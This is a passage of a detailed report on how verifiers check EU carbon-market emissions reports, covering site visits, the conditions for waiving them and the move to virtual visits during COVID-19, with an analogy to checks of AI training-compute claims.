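# Site visits by emissions verifiers, remote verification during COVID-19, and what visits to data centers would add to checks of AI training compute

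## How emissions reports are verified in the EU carbon market

The European Union's Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) is a carbon market that opened in 2005. The EU caps the total greenhouse gas emissions of the plants and airlines in the system and issues allowances up to that cap, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in other gases. Companies get some allowances free, buy others at auction and trade them with one another. Once a year, the company that runs a plant (the "operator" of an "installation" in EU law) reports the plant's emissions and surrenders one allowance per reported tonne.

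The operator measures its own emissions, and a low figure saves it money. If a plant emits 400,000 tonnes but reports 380,000, its operator keeps 20,000 allowances that it owed. If allowances cost 70 euros each, the operator saves 1.4 million euros in a single year. An honest underestimate has the same effect.

For this reason, an independent firm, the verifier, must check each report before it goes to the authorities. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018), known as the Accreditation and Verification Regulation (AVR), sets out the verifier's duties. The verifier must generally also visit the plant. How much the visit adds depends on what the verifier can already establish from documents, which take up most of the process.

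### From the monitoring plan to the authority

An emissions report starts with a monitoring plan, which the operator writes before the reporting year and sends to the competent authority, the national body that oversees the system. The plan sets out what the operator will measure, where and how. It defines the plant's boundaries and lists its source streams, the fuels and materials whose use causes emissions. According to the European Commission's general guidance on the AVR, first published in 2012, the plan is part of the plant's permit, and the plant may not emit without a permit.

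The operator then collects data throughout the calendar year as the plan prescribes. Some plants measure the concentration and flow of gas in the stack. Others calculate emissions from the amount of fuel they burn and factors for its energy and carbon content. After the year ends, the operator compiles the figures into an emissions report, which it must submit to the competent authority with the verifier's opinion by 31 March. Some countries require both earlier, but no earlier than 28 February.

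If the verifier cannot approve the report, the authority must estimate the emissions itself, erring on the high side. It must do the same if its spot checks reveal that the verifier lacked proper accreditation or departed from the AVR. Some countries review all reports, while others review a sample chosen by risk. The European Commission has since copied this process, with later deadlines, for fuel suppliers in a second trading system that covers buildings and road transport. *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2025), the Commission's guidance document for that system, describes the arrangement.

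The operator chooses and pays the verifier, so the verifier depends for its income on clients whose reports it may have to reject. Several rules are meant to limit this conflict of interest, though they do not remove it. *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2022), the European Commission's quick guide for operators, describes how a national accreditation body assesses each verifier, monitors it every year and sends staff on some site visits to watch the auditors work. A lead auditor who has verified the same plant for five years in a row may not verify it for the next three. An authority that finds significant errors the verifier should have caught must tell the accreditation body.

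### Reasonable assurance and materiality

Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence that a report contains no material misstatement. The verifier expresses it by stating positively that the report is free of such misstatements, and must have enough evidence to support that statement.

Errors and omissions count as material when they exceed the materiality level, which is 5% of total reported emissions for plants that emit up to 500,000 tonnes a year and 2% for larger plants.

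Verifiers in the EU ETS must test a client's internal controls. Auditors in other fields often do not have to, because they give only limited assurance, stating that nothing has come to their attention to suggest a material error. The European Commission accepts that no amount of work can eliminate the risk of a verifier missing such an error, partly because much of the evidence is "persuasive rather than conclusive".

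The operator must correct every error the verifier finds, however small. The Commission's guidance states that "materiality is not a tolerance band". The materiality level affects how closely the verifier checks the report and what happens when an error stays uncorrected. In the example above, the missing 20,000 tonnes are 5.3% of the 380,000 reported, just enough for the report to fail verification. A verifier may also treat a smaller error as material if its nature or circumstances warrant that. For a plant that reports 5 million tonnes, even 2% is 100,000 tonnes.

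### Planning the verification

Before signing a contract, the verifier has to decide whether it has the right people for the plant and how many days the work will take. The contract must let the verifier charge for more time if problems turn up. The Commission recommends that verifiers start by September of the reporting year, which leaves time to correct errors before the March deadline.

The verifier starts with a strategic analysis (Article 11 of the AVR). It reads the permit, the monitoring plan, the operator's description of how data move from meter to report, and the operator's correspondence with the authority. It then assesses how complex the plant is and checks that the monitoring plan it was given is the latest approved version. If the operator has added a major new emission source without approval, the verifier tells the operator to seek approval from the authority and in principle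 stops work until the approval arrives.

The verifier then carries out a risk analysis (Article 12), which covers two risks on the operator's side and one on the verifier's own. Inherent risk is the risk that a figure contains a material error before anyone checks it. Control risk is the risk that the operator's own checks fail to prevent or catch such an error. Detection risk is the risk that the verifier also misses it. At a plant that burns coal, for example, a clerk might type the weight of each delivery into a spreadsheet. The inherent risk is that the clerk enters some weights wrongly. The control risk is that a colleague, who compares the spreadsheet with the supplier's invoices each month, overlooks the errors. The detection risk is that the verifier, who tests a sample of deliveries, picks only ones that were entered correctly.

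In the European Court of Auditors' *Assurance model*, the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion is inherent risk multiplied by control risk and detection risk. Suppose the Court's own figures apply to the coal plant, with an inherent risk of 0.6, a control risk of 0.15, and a verifier who accepts a 5% risk of a wrong opinion. Detection risk can then be as high as 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.15), or about 0.55, so fairly light testing is enough. If nobody compares the spreadsheet with the invoices, control risk rises to 1. The permitted detection risk then falls to 0.05 / 0.6, or about 0.08, so the verifier has to test far more deliveries.

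The European Commission prescribes no such numbers for emissions. It defines the overall risk only as "a function of" the other three, so the arithmetic illustrates the reasoning, and verifiers don't have to apply it as a formula. The reasoning holds in general, and the Commission repeats it in its note on sampling. The verifier takes the inherent and control risks as given and adjusts its own testing until detection risk is low enough.

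The verifier uses the risk analysis to draw up a verification plan (Article 13), which contains a programme of work, a test plan for the operator's controls and a sampling plan for the data. If testing turns up more errors than expected, the verifier must revise the risk analysis and enlarge the samples.

### Testing controls and data

Articles 14 to 20 cover the detailed testing. *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2012), a European Commission guidance note on this stage, describes several ways to test a control and their limits. The verifier can ask staff how a check works, but their answers alone are not sufficient evidence that it works. It can watch someone calibrate a meter, but this only shows how the calibration was done at that moment, and people may behave differently when watched. It can inspect records, but their reliability depends on who made them and under what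 controls. If doubt remains, the verifier carries out the check itself and compares the results.

The verifier can't assume that computer systems handle emissions data correctly, and has to test the path the data take through them. A script may contain an error, or someone may have overwritten last month's spreadsheet with this month's before making a backup.

The verifier first checks whether the data are plausible. It compares emissions with the previous year's emissions, with production and with fuel use, and asks the operator to explain anything odd, with evidence. For example, if production rose by a tenth while fuel use fell, a new boiler may be the reason, but the operator has to document it.

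### Tracing a figure to its primary source

In the main document check, called tracing, the verifier follows a figure in the report back through each processing step to the first record of the quantity, such as a meter reading, a supplier's invoice or a laboratory result.

Suppose a plant reports 20,196 tonnes of carbon dioxide from natural gas. The operator's spreadsheet gives the calculation: 10 million cubic metres of gas, at 36 megajoules per cubic metre, contain 360 terajoules of energy, and each terajoule releases 56.1 tonnes. The verifier first redoes the sum. It then takes each input separately:

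- The gas volume should match the year's invoices or meter readings. An invoice may run from mid-December to mid-January, in which case the verifier checks that the parts assigned to the two years add up to the invoiced total. If the volume comes from the operator's own meter, the verifier also looks for calibration records and for a consistent correction to standard temperature and pressure.
- The energy content should match laboratory reports for the right batches of gas, and the laboratory needs either accreditation for those tests or other proof of competence.
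- The emission factor of 56.1 may be a standard value, which the verifier looks up in the national inventory or other source that the monitoring plan names.

Finally, the verifier can compare the total with the gas supplier's data, which is especially strong evidence because the operator did not produce it.

The AVR also has the verifier trace data in the opposite direction, from primary records to the report. This can expose omissions. For example, a diesel invoice that matches no line in the report suggests that the operator left out a source stream. But if the operator neither reports a fuel nor hands over any record of it, the verifier can discover it only through outside evidence or by seeing the equipment that burns it. Tracing is therefore much stronger evidence that the reported figures are right than that the report is complete.

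### Site visit, review and opinion

At one or more points in this process, the verifier makes the site visit that Article 21 requires, to examine measuring devices, interview staff and check that the list of source streams is complete. Much of the testing can take place during the visit.

The verifier reports any errors to the operator, who must correct them. If any remain uncorrected when the opinion is due, the verifier asks the operator for the causes and judges whether the remaining errors together are material (Article 22). The verifier then gives its complete file to an independent reviewer who took no part in the work (Article 25). The reviewer checks that the team followed the procedures and that the evidence supports the conclusion. The file must be clear enough for the accreditation body to make the same assessment later, and the competent authority may ask to see it.

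Under Article 27, the verifier can give one of four opinions: the report is satisfactory; it contains material misstatements that the operator did not correct; the scope of the verifier's work was too limited to yield enough evidence; or breaches of the monitoring plan or permit leave matters too unclear for reasonable assurance. The verifier can give either of the last two without finding a wrong number, so an operator that cannot support its figures fails verification even if they are correct. The authority then replaces those figures with a conservative estimate.

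### Compute claims

The Commission has allowed one type of report to pass without a human verifier. Since 2025, airlines have had to monitor their climate effects other than those of carbon dioxide, such as condensation trails. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1192* (2025), which amended the AVR, a report on these effects counts as verified if the Commission's tracking system, or another tool it has approved, fills it in automatically and the airline neither supplies nor alters the input data. If an airline enters its own data, the Commission considers an independent check essential.

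A compute claim is a developer's statement of how much training compute an AI model used, or that the model stayed below a threshold. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Like an airline's own data, the claim comes from the party being checked. The developer holds the records of which chips ran and for how long, and calculates the total itself, much as an operator meters its own fuel. Where a rule places duties on models above a threshold, the developer also benefits from a low figure. A regulator or auditor who receives the claim has to decide whether the developer's documents are enough or whether someone must inspect the machines.

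## What a verifier checks by visiting a site

A verifier who works only from documents depends on the operator to hand over the right ones. At the plant, the verifier can compare the operator's description with the equipment. EU law did not require site visits at first.

### How the visit became compulsory

Annex V of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003), which created the carbon market, sets out criteria for verification. Verifiers must check information on site "where appropriate", and must use spot-checks to judge how reliable it is. They must also evaluate every source of emissions in the plant, so they need to know what all the sources are. The operator has to show that its data are consistent, that it collected them to proper scientific standards and that its records are complete. Records can look complete even if they leave out a whole boiler.

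The words "where appropriate" allowed verification without a site visit, and the Commission's 2007 monitoring guidelines contained a similar phrase. The United Kingdom, then part of the system, interpreted the phrase narrowly. The Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Guidance on Annual Verification for emissions from stationary installations* (2012) required verifiers to visit "in virtually all cases". A few months later, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 600/2012* (2012) dropped the qualifier for the whole EU. The AVR replaced that regulation in 2018 and kept the duty in nearly the same words. Recital 11, in the AVR's preamble, adds that verifiers should skip the visit only under specific conditions.

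Article 21 of the AVR lists what the visit is for. The verifier assesses how measuring devices and monitoring systems operate, interviews staff, and gathers enough evidence to decide whether the report is free of material misstatements. For an emissions report, it also assesses the plant's boundaries and whether the lists of source streams and emission sources are complete. (An emission source is the equipment or process that releases the gas, such as a boiler.)

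### Meters and monitoring systems

The verifier finds each important meter in the pipework and compares its serial number with the ones in the monitoring plan and on the calibration certificate. If the operator has replaced a meter, the certificate on file may belong to the old one.

The verifier then looks at how the operator has installed the meter. The European Commission tells verifiers to check that the meter has enough straight pipe on either side, that it sits in the right plane, and that the flow stays within the meter's design range. Gas swirls as it leaves a bend, which makes some types of meter misread the flow. Suppose a meter just after a bend reads 6% low all year. The calibration certificate is accurate, because the laboratory tested the meter on a straight pipe, and the operator copied the readings correctly into its spreadsheet. The documents are all consistent, yet the total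 is materially wrong. The gas supplier's invoices might expose the error, but only if the supplier has its own meter.

Similar failures can occur between the meter and the report. To compare volumes of gas, an operator converts them to a standard temperature, usually with a sensor in the pipe. If the sensor breaks, someone may type in a fixed value of 15°C and forget about it. If the gas actually averages 5°C, it is denser than the system assumes, and the plant under-reports it by about 3.5%. That error is material for a plant that emits more than 500,000 tonnes. A verifier might notice from the log that the temperature never changes, and can see at the pipe that the sensor is disconnected.

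### Interviews

The verifier talks to the people who handle the emissions data, such as the technician who reads the meters and the clerk who compiles the spreadsheet. The European Commission wants verifiers to find out whether these people are competent at the task and familiar with it, whether anyone has conflicting duties, and who takes over when someone leaves.

Suppose the operator's procedure requires a colleague to check the clerk's gas figures every month. The colleague left in April, and since then the clerk has filled in both boxes on the form. The file contains the required twelve completed forms. When the verifier asks the clerk to describe last month's check, the verifier learns that nobody made one.

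An answer like this needs support from other evidence, such as staff records, but it tells the verifier where to look. Most planned interviews could also be done by telephone. On site, the verifier can talk to workers the operator did not choose or prepare, such as a shift worker at the boiler.

### Boundaries

The boundary of an installation determines which equipment's emissions the operator must report. The verifier walks round the plant with the site plan and the permit and checks that they match the actual chimneys, fuel tanks and pipes.

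Errors in reporting boundaries tend to occur where two companies share a site. One firm might lease a boiler house from its neighbour, and each might believe that the other reports the boiler. Each firm would then consider its own records complete. In other cases, both firms report the same boiler. According to the Department of Energy and Climate Change, early verifications in the UK found permits with inconsistent lists of sources, and regulators then had to amend the permits.

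When a report determines how many free allowances a plant receives, the verifier also has to check the boundaries between parts of the plant and the technical connections between them. A presentation at the *11th EU ETS Compliance Conference* lists complex flows of heat and materials between installations as hard to check by video.

The verifier uses the monitoring plan that the competent authority approved as its reference point. Under Article 7 of the AVR, it must also report any breach of the monitoring rules that it discovers, even if the breach is in the approved plan itself.

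### A diesel generator that no document mentions

Suppose a plant reports 40,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, all from natural gas. The verifier checks the reported gas use against the supplier's invoices, and they match. The emission factor and the arithmetic are correct, and emissions per unit of output are close to last year's.

A diesel generator stands behind the workshop. The operator hired it while the grid company upgraded the plant's power connection. The generator has a fuel input of 2.5 megawatts, and in a little over five months it has burned about 930,000 litres of diesel and emitted 2,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Its omission from the emissions report is material because it exceeds the threshold of 5% of the plant's reported emissions, which is 2,000 tonnes. At 70 euros per allowance, the omission would save the operator 175,000 euros.

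No document in the verifier's file mentions the hired diesel generator. The hire company brings the fuel and charges for electricity, so the operator has no diesel invoices, and its accountants have booked the cost as equipment hire. The operator wrote the monitoring plan before the generator arrived. The gas figures balance because the generator burns no gas. Comparing emissions with production would not reveal it either, because the generator replaced grid electricity, which does not count towards the plant's own emissions.

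An operator may leave out small combustion units by mistake. For a time, UK regulators ignored units below 3 megawatts when deciding whether an existing plant was large enough to fall under the system, but once a plant was in the system, its small units counted too. An operator could easily confuse the two rules, and the Department of Energy and Climate Change warned verifiers to watch for these accidental omissions.

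Walking round the plant, the verifier sees an exhaust pipe, a fuel tank and a thick cable running into the workshop, and asks what they are for. They belong to a hired generator, whose hour counter shows about 3,750 hours. The verifier can now ask for the hire contract and the hire company's delivery notes, which show how many litres of fuel were delivered. The operator corrects its report to 42,500 tonnes and reports the missing source stream to the competent authority, which must approve the change to the monitoring plan.

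A verifier at a desk could have found the generator by asking for the electricity bills, which would show a sharp drop. But a plant has thousands of documents with no obvious bearing on its emissions, and the verifier would have needed a reason to ask for the bills. Seeing the generator gave the verifier that reason, though working out how many tonnes it emitted still required documents.

### Access and other locations

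The operator must give the verifier access to its sites. Article 21 does not let the verifier enter by force, but if the operator refuses access, its report may fail verification for lack of evidence. The authority's conservative estimate of emissions may then cost the operator more than disclosing what it withheld would have.

A verifier may also need to visit offices away from the plant. Many companies send meter readings to a head office, where someone converts them into tonnes of emissions. Even if the readings are correct, a clerk there could assign some of the plant's gas to a sister plant, and staff at the plant may never see the final figures. Under Article 21, the verifier therefore uses its risk analysis to decide whether to visit headquarters and other offices.

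The Department of Energy and Climate Change considered it generally inadequate for a verifier to visit only a company's head office and not the plant, and required the regulator's written agreement for this. It also rejected visiting a sample of a company's plants and drawing conclusions about the rest. Finding a generator at one plant does not show a verifier what equipment is at another.

### Why an airline's site is an office

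In practice, an airline's site is usually an office. Article 3 of the AVR defines an aircraft operator's site as the locations where the operator defines and manages its monitoring, including those where it controls and stores the relevant data. The European Commission has since adopted a similar definition for fuel suppliers in the second trading system. The AVR has no such definition for industrial plants, but *EU ETS Inspections* (2018), a European Commission guidance document for authorities, treats the site as the place where the installation stands.

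The definition of a site for airlines is narrower than the original law suggested. Annex V of the directive refers to the sites an airline uses to operate its flights, which could include airports and hangars.

The verifier can stay in the office because other organisations track the planes. It must check the airline's list of flights against air traffic data, including data from Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe. This check can reveal flights the airline left out. The verifier also compares the fuel the airline says it burned with the fuel it bought.

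There is no comparable register of every boiler and generator in Europe's factories, so a verifier has to visit a plant to see what equipment it has. A gas supplier knows how much gas it delivered, but not whether the customer also burns diesel.

### Inspections by the authority

Competent authorities also visit plants, partly for the same reasons as verifiers. EU law does not require these inspections, though the European Court of Auditors has called on member states to make more use of them. An authority may inspect a plant before approving its monitoring plan, or later to check whether the plan still matches the plant. It may also visit to follow up a doubtful report, or to collect data for estimating emissions when the operator has not submitted a verified report.

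The operator pays the verifier, and the European Commission accepts that, even with accreditation, there is some risk of "unduly benevolent verification opinions" or of superficial work for an unrealistically low fee. Inspectors work for the state but visit much less often. In the Commission's example, a country with 150 installations and the budget for 40 inspections a year inspects the 20 riskiest plants every two years, 60 medium-risk plants every four years and the 70 safest every eight years, which leaves six or seven inspections a year for special cases. A low-risk plant could therefore run an unlisted generator for years before an inspector came, whereas the verifier normally comes every year.

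Inspectors have more freedom on site than verifiers, who have to cover their whole plan. An inspector can spend the day on one suspicious fuel. Inspections may also be unannounced, although the country may need to pass a law allowing this. If inspectors have to estimate a plant's emissions, they may read the meters themselves, make the operator recalibrate them and take fuel samples for analysis. An inspection can lead directly to penalties, whereas a verifier can only report what it found and refuse to approve the figures.

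The authority cannot delegate its own visits to the verifier, so it must send its own staff if it needs to see a plant before approving the monitoring plan. In the example above, an inspection before the year began would have missed the generator, which had not yet arrived.

### What a visit can miss

The operator normally knows when the verifier is coming, and its staff lead the tour. They can tidy the records, have the best technician on shift and choose a route that avoids the workshop. Hiding a large generator is harder than leaving an invoice out of a file, but an operator with a few weeks' notice could have the generator taken away.

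Limited time also restricts what a verifier can check. The European Commission tells inspectors that a "complete check of everything" will usually be impossible, and a verifier at a refinery with hundreds of meters faces the same problem. It chooses which meters to check based on its risk analysis, and may miss a faulty one.

The most serious limit of a site visit is that it usually lasts a day or so, while the report covers a year. Some equipment records its past use. A gas meter shows the total volume that has passed through it, and the generator's counter shows its running hours. But if the hire company had collected the generator in September and the verifier had come in October, the counter would have gone with it. To learn of it, the verifier would have had to notice an unused cable or meet someone who remembered the noise. Article 21 allows visits at more than one point in the process,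 which helps with equipment that is on site for only part of the year, but each visit adds to the cost.

A verifier also cannot check some of the figures in an emissions report by eye. For example, even at the site, it needs laboratory results to check the carbon content of the coal a boiler burns.

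## When a site visit may be skipped

Under the AVR, verifiers normally visit the site for every emissions report, but Articles 31 to 33 let them skip the visit in some cases. When a visit is waived, nobody visits the plant for that report, in person or by video. Separate rules cover video visits, which the law allows when an emergency prevents travel. The European Commission limits waivers mainly to plants whose figures a verifier can check from a desk, often because someone other than the operator has measured the fuel.

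### The steps of the test

A verifier can skip the visit only if all of the following are true:

1. Its risk analysis supports the decision.
2. It can access all relevant data remotely.
3. The plant meets at least one of the conditions in Article 32, such as burning only natural gas that passes through a regulated meter.
4. The AVR does not make the visit compulsory for another reason, such as a change of verifier.
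5. The competent authority approves, unless the plant has low emissions, which means less than 25,000 tonnes a year.

A plant can meet every other requirement and still fail on the risk analysis. Suppose a plant burns only gas, but the verifier found several errors in last year's report, and the clerk who handled the data has since left. The verifier should then visit the plant, and Article 31 does not oblige the verifier to use a waiver.

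A verifier can skip the site visit only if it has remote access to all the relevant data. This excludes some plants that otherwise look suitable, such as those where the operator keeps its delivery notes in binders at the boiler house. Scanning a selection of the notes would not be enough.

If the verifier decides to skip the visit, it tells the operator, who then applies to the competent authority for approval. The authority considers the results of the risk analysis and the evidence that the plant meets the other requirements. Its approval matters because a waiver can save the operator part of the fee and the verifier a day of staff time, so neither has much reason to argue for a visit.

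Plants with low emissions are exempt only from the requirement that the authority approve skipping a visit. The verifier must still state in its verification report that it skipped the visit and why, so the authority can find out afterwards. The exemption spares the authorities a lot of paperwork. According to the European Commission's *Technical information* (2025), 4,872 of the 8,704 plants in the system in 2024, or 56%, had low emissions. Even if each of them had emitted the full 25,000 tonnes, together they would have produced less than 12% of the 1,033 million tonnes that all plants reported.

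### Visits the verifier must always make

A verifier must visit a plant the first time it verifies the plant's report, because it has never compared the monitoring plan with the equipment and can't judge remotely whether the two match. The rule applies to the verifier as a firm, so when the firm replaces its lead auditor after five years, the new auditor may sign off a report without having seen the plant.

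The verifier must also visit if it did not do so in either of the two preceding reporting periods. A plant that keeps the same verifier therefore gets a visit for at least every third report. For example, a verifier that visits for the 2024 report can skip the visits for 2025 and 2026 but must visit for 2027. OPRED (2020), the United Kingdom's environmental regulator for offshore oil and gas, likewise described a visit every three years as the minimum.

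The time between two visits can be slightly longer than three years, because the verifier may visit early in one verification and late in another. If it visited in September 2024 for the 2024 report and in March 2028 for the 2027 report, the visits would be three and a half years apart.

A verifier must also visit if the monitoring plan changed significantly during the reporting period, for example because a plant started to burn a new fuel. The AVR makes an exception if the operator changed only a default value, such as a standard figure for a fuel's carbon content, which the verifier can look up. The rule works only if the operator reports the change, so an operator that brings in new equipment without updating its monitoring plan doesn't trigger it.

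Finally, the verifier must visit a plant when checking the data that determine its free allowances. Existing plants submit these data in a baseline data report, and new plants in a new entrant data report. Operators that apply for free allowances submit a baseline data report every five years, according to the European Commission, so the verifier must visit their plants for that report even if the three-year cycle would not require it.

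### The conditions in Article 32

The conditions depend partly on how much a plant emits. Category A plants emit less than 50,000 tonnes a year, category B plants between 50,000 and 500,000, and category C plants more than that. Some conditions also allow "de minimis" source streams in addition to the main fuel. Under the EU's monitoring rules, the combined emissions from these streams must stay below 1,000 tonnes a year or 2% of the plant's emissions, whichever is higher, with an upper limit of 20,000 tonnes.

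A fiscal meter is one whose readings determine what a customer pays or owes in tax, so the law regulates its accuracy. Some conditions concern the annual activity level report, in which an operator reports production or heat so that the authority can adjust the operator's free allowances. To calculate these allowances, the rules divide a plant into "sub-installations", each with its own formula.

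| Condition | What the plant must be like | What replaces the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas only (point 1) | Category A or B; no other source streams except de minimis ones | A fiscal meter, with default values or the gas transporter's own analysis |
| One simple fuel (point 2) | Category A or B; no process emissions; default values only; a simplified monitoring plan | A fiscal meter or the supplier's invoices |
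| Low emissions (point 3) | Less than 25,000 tonnes; one simple fuel; no process emissions; default values only | A fiscal meter or the supplier's invoices |
| One product (point 3a) | Meets point 1, 2 or 3; a single sub-installation, with allowances based on output of one product | A financial audit that covered the production data |
| One dominant activity (point 3b) | Meets point 1, 2 or 3; at most two sub-installations, the smaller with under 5% of the free allowances | Data that let the verifier check the split; also a financial audit if the larger part's allowances depend on a product |
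| Heat only (point 3c) | Meets point 1, 2 or 3; free allowances only for heat or district heating | Data that let the verifier check any split between sub-installations |
| Unmanned site (point 4) | Meters send data directly to another location; one person manages all the data | An earlier meter inspection by the operator or a laboratory, and a signed document or dated photographs showing no changes since |
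| Remote or inaccessible site (point 5) | For example, an offshore platform; another location receives and processes the data, with good quality assurance | The same inspection and proof as for an unmanned site |

The fiscal meter is the strongest of these safeguards. If it reads low, the gas supplier loses money, so the supplier has a reason to find the fault. The operator would gain from a low reading but usually has no control over the meter. Invoices offer similar protection, but less when the plant has a fuel tank. Oil bought in December may still be in the tank in January, and the verifier then depends on the operator's record of the tank level. Solid fuel qualifies only if the plant burns it without storing it first, presumably because a verifier can't measure a stockpile remotely.

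Default values remove another reason to visit. An operator that uses them takes no fuel samples, so the verifier has no sampling procedure to watch. Until 2024, plants that burned only gas had to use default values to qualify for a waiver. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1321* (2024) extended the condition to plants where the gas transporter determines the gas's energy and carbon content with legally controlled online analysers, and the operator must not process the results. The Commission reasoned that the risks were similar because the operator has no influence on the figures in either case. The change probably helps category B plants most, because the monitoring rules generally require more exact methods from larger plants.

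The condition for one simple fuel applies only to plants with a simplified monitoring plan. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2021) lists only eight countries that allowed such plans for industrial plants in 2020. In other countries, a plant that emitted 30,000 tonnes from fuel oil alone could get a waiver only if its site was unmanned or remote.

The conditions for activity level reports guard against a different error, overstated production. An operator may gain from overstating production because higher production can bring more free allowances. A financial auditor has its own reason to check production, since it affects the company's sales and stock figures.

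The conditions for unmanned and remote sites don't limit a plant's size or the number of fuels it uses, so even a category C plant may qualify. Their safeguards are weaker than a fiscal meter, because the operator may do its own meter inspection and supplies the proof that nothing has changed. A dated photograph can show that the same meter is still in the pipe, but not what is outside the frame. The Commission seems to accept this because such sites are hard to reach and an unmanned site has nobody for the verifier to interview.

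### A dairy and a brickworks

Suppose a dairy reports 32,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2025. Its boilers burn natural gas measured by the network company's fiscal meter, and it uses default values for the gas. Monthly tests of a diesel emergency generator add about 15 tonnes. The same verifier has checked the dairy's reports since 2023 and visited for the 2024 report. During 2025, the dairy changed its monitoring plan once, to adopt an updated default value.

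The verifier finds little risk of a material error, since the dairy has one main fuel and the gas company measures it. The verifier can view the gas bills, meter readings and diesel receipts online. The dairy meets the condition for natural gas because the generator's diesel is a de minimis source stream. A visit is not compulsory, because the verifier is not new, it visited last year, and a change to a default value does not require one. Because the dairy emits more than 25,000 tonnes, its operator has to apply to the competent authority, which approves the waiver.

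The dairy receives free allowances for the heat it produces, so the verifier also has to check its activity level report. This report needs its own waiver, which the dairy can get under the condition for heat. If nothing changes, the verifier can skip the visit for 2026 too, but has to return for 2027.

A brickworks with lower emissions can still fail the test. Suppose one reports 20,000 tonnes, of which 17,000 come from natural gas that passes through a fiscal meter. The other 3,000 come from carbonates in the clay, which release carbon dioxide in the kiln. The verifier visited last year, considers the risk low and can access all the data remotely. Skipping this year's visit would not require the authority's approval.

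However, the brickworks meets none of the conditions. The clay is a second source stream, and at 3,000 tonnes it is too large to count as de minimis. It also produces process emissions, which come from the material itself rather than from burning fuel, so the conditions for a single fuel don't apply. The site is neither unmanned nor remote.

The verifier therefore has to visit the brickworks. The operator digs the clay from its own pit, so no supplier's invoice shows how much it used. It also chooses which samples to send to the laboratory. On site, the verifier can look at the scales and ask the workers to show where in the pit they take samples.

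### Equipment that a waiver can hide

The plant with the hired diesel generator, described above, would probably have qualified for a waiver. It reported only natural gas, so it would have met that condition on paper if it had a fiscal meter and used default values. The rule on significant changes would not have required a visit, because the operator had not updated its monitoring plan when the generator arrived. The authority would have had to approve the waiver, but it would have relied on much the same documents as the verifier.

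The generator's 2,500 tonnes were well above the de minimis limit. If the operator had declared the generator, the plant would have lost its eligibility for a waiver. Because the operator left it out, the plant appeared to have only one source stream. The verifier would have checked this by walking round the plant.

The safeguards in Article 32 give good evidence about the fuels that an operator reports, but little evidence that it has reported all of them. Only the conditions for unmanned and remote sites require proof that the plant hasn't changed, and the operator supplies that proof. For other plants, the verifier relies on what it saw during its last visit and on the operator to report any changes since. Any similar test for skipping visits to data centers would have to address the same gap.

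The three-year rule limits how long an omission can last before a verifier visits. If the generator ran continuously, it would emit about 5,800 tonnes a year. Over two years without a visit, the operator could leave out 11,700 tonnes, which would save it about 820,000 euros at 70 euros per allowance. At the next visit, the verifier could find the generator if it was still there.

The authority's own inspectors might find it sooner, but only 18 of 30 countries listed on-site inspections of plants among their compliance measures for 2024, according to the European Commission.

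### Small airlines

Article 33 has a shorter test for small airlines that calculate their fuel use with approved simplified tools, such as one from Eurocontrol. The verifier can skip the visit if its risk analysis supports this and it can access all the relevant data remotely. The verifier does not need the authority's approval, and the article lists no cases where a visit is compulsory. In 2024, 168 of the 393 aircraft operators in the system counted as small emitters.

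If the tool produces the whole report without input from the airline, the verifier may also skip much of the detailed testing of data and controls. A visit to the airline's office would add little, since air traffic data can reveal missing flights.

### How many visits verifiers skip

Countries report to the Commission, in an annual questionnaire, how many site visits were waived. The European Environment Agency compiled the answers for 2015 in a 2017 report. In 2015, five countries waived visits to 107 plants that emitted more than 25,000 tonnes, up from 43 in 2014. They waived these visits only under the conditions for natural gas and for remote sites.

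The increase may simply reflect that waivers were new. According to AWAC's *Visites de site par le vérificateur* (2015), a presentation by the climate agency of Belgium's Walloon region, visits were compulsory for 2013 emissions, and waivers became possible only from 2014. Waivers were also still rare among plants that emitted more than 25,000 tonnes. Verifiers skipped fewer than 4% of visits in this group, even if the total includes only the roughly 3,000 plants then in the system that emitted more than 50,000 tonnes.

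Waivers were much more common for plants with low emissions, although only 15 of the 31 countries reported any. Sweden waived the most visits, 217, covering 33% of its plants in this group. Denmark waived the largest share, at 40%. The most a country could sustain is about two-thirds, even if every plant qualified, because a verifier has to visit each plant at least every third year.

These figures are old. The number of plants in the system fell from 10,944 in 2015 to 8,704 in 2024, partly because the United Kingdom left, and the Commission has since widened the condition for natural gas.

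In the questionnaire in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1162* (2025), the European Commission still asks each country how many visits to plants emitting more than 25,000 tonnes verifiers skipped, under which condition and in which industry. It asks for only one total for plants with low emissions and another for small airlines. The Commission's technical summary for 2024 gives the number of complaints about verifiers and of rejected emissions reports, but not the number of waived visits. Even a current count would not show how many errors verifiers would have found on those visits.

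## How virtual site visits were accepted during COVID-19

When COVID-19 reached Europe in early 2020, the AVR required verifiers to visit a plant unless they could use a waiver. Waivers depended on a plant's fuels, meters and location, so a travel ban did not make a plant eligible. Within a year, the Commission had added a third option, the virtual site visit, which has the same purpose as a physical visit but is done by live video, screen sharing and remote access to data. The Commission meant it for emergencies, but the rule has no end date and stayed in force after the pandemic.

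### The reports for 2019

The pandemic arrived near the end of the annual verification cycle. Verified reports for 2019 were due by 31 March 2020, and verifiers who followed the Commission's advice had started work the previous September. Most had probably made their site visits before governments restricted travel.

Verifiers checked only a few of the 2019 emissions reports through virtual site visits, in late February and March 2020. Hissnauer (2020) reported this in *NAB experiences with Virtual Site Visits*, a presentation for the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies.

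The lockdown disrupted shipping more. Ships were not yet in the carbon market, but a separate EU regulation already required verification of their emissions, and verifiers had scheduled much of that work for March and April 2020. Verifiers and other certification firms quickly adapted their methods to remote work. When Hissnauer spoke in November, they still had little experience of virtual visits in the EU ETS but more from other schemes.

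### Waivers for offshore platforms in 2020

The United Kingdom left the EU in January 2020 but applied EU rules until the end of the year. On 8 April, OPRED told offshore operators that they still had to comply with environmental law, and promised to be flexible about difficulties caused by the pandemic. It applied this policy to verifiers' visits in a later notice, *Regulating Offshore Oil and Gas Installations during the Coronavirus (Covid-19) Outbreak* (2020).

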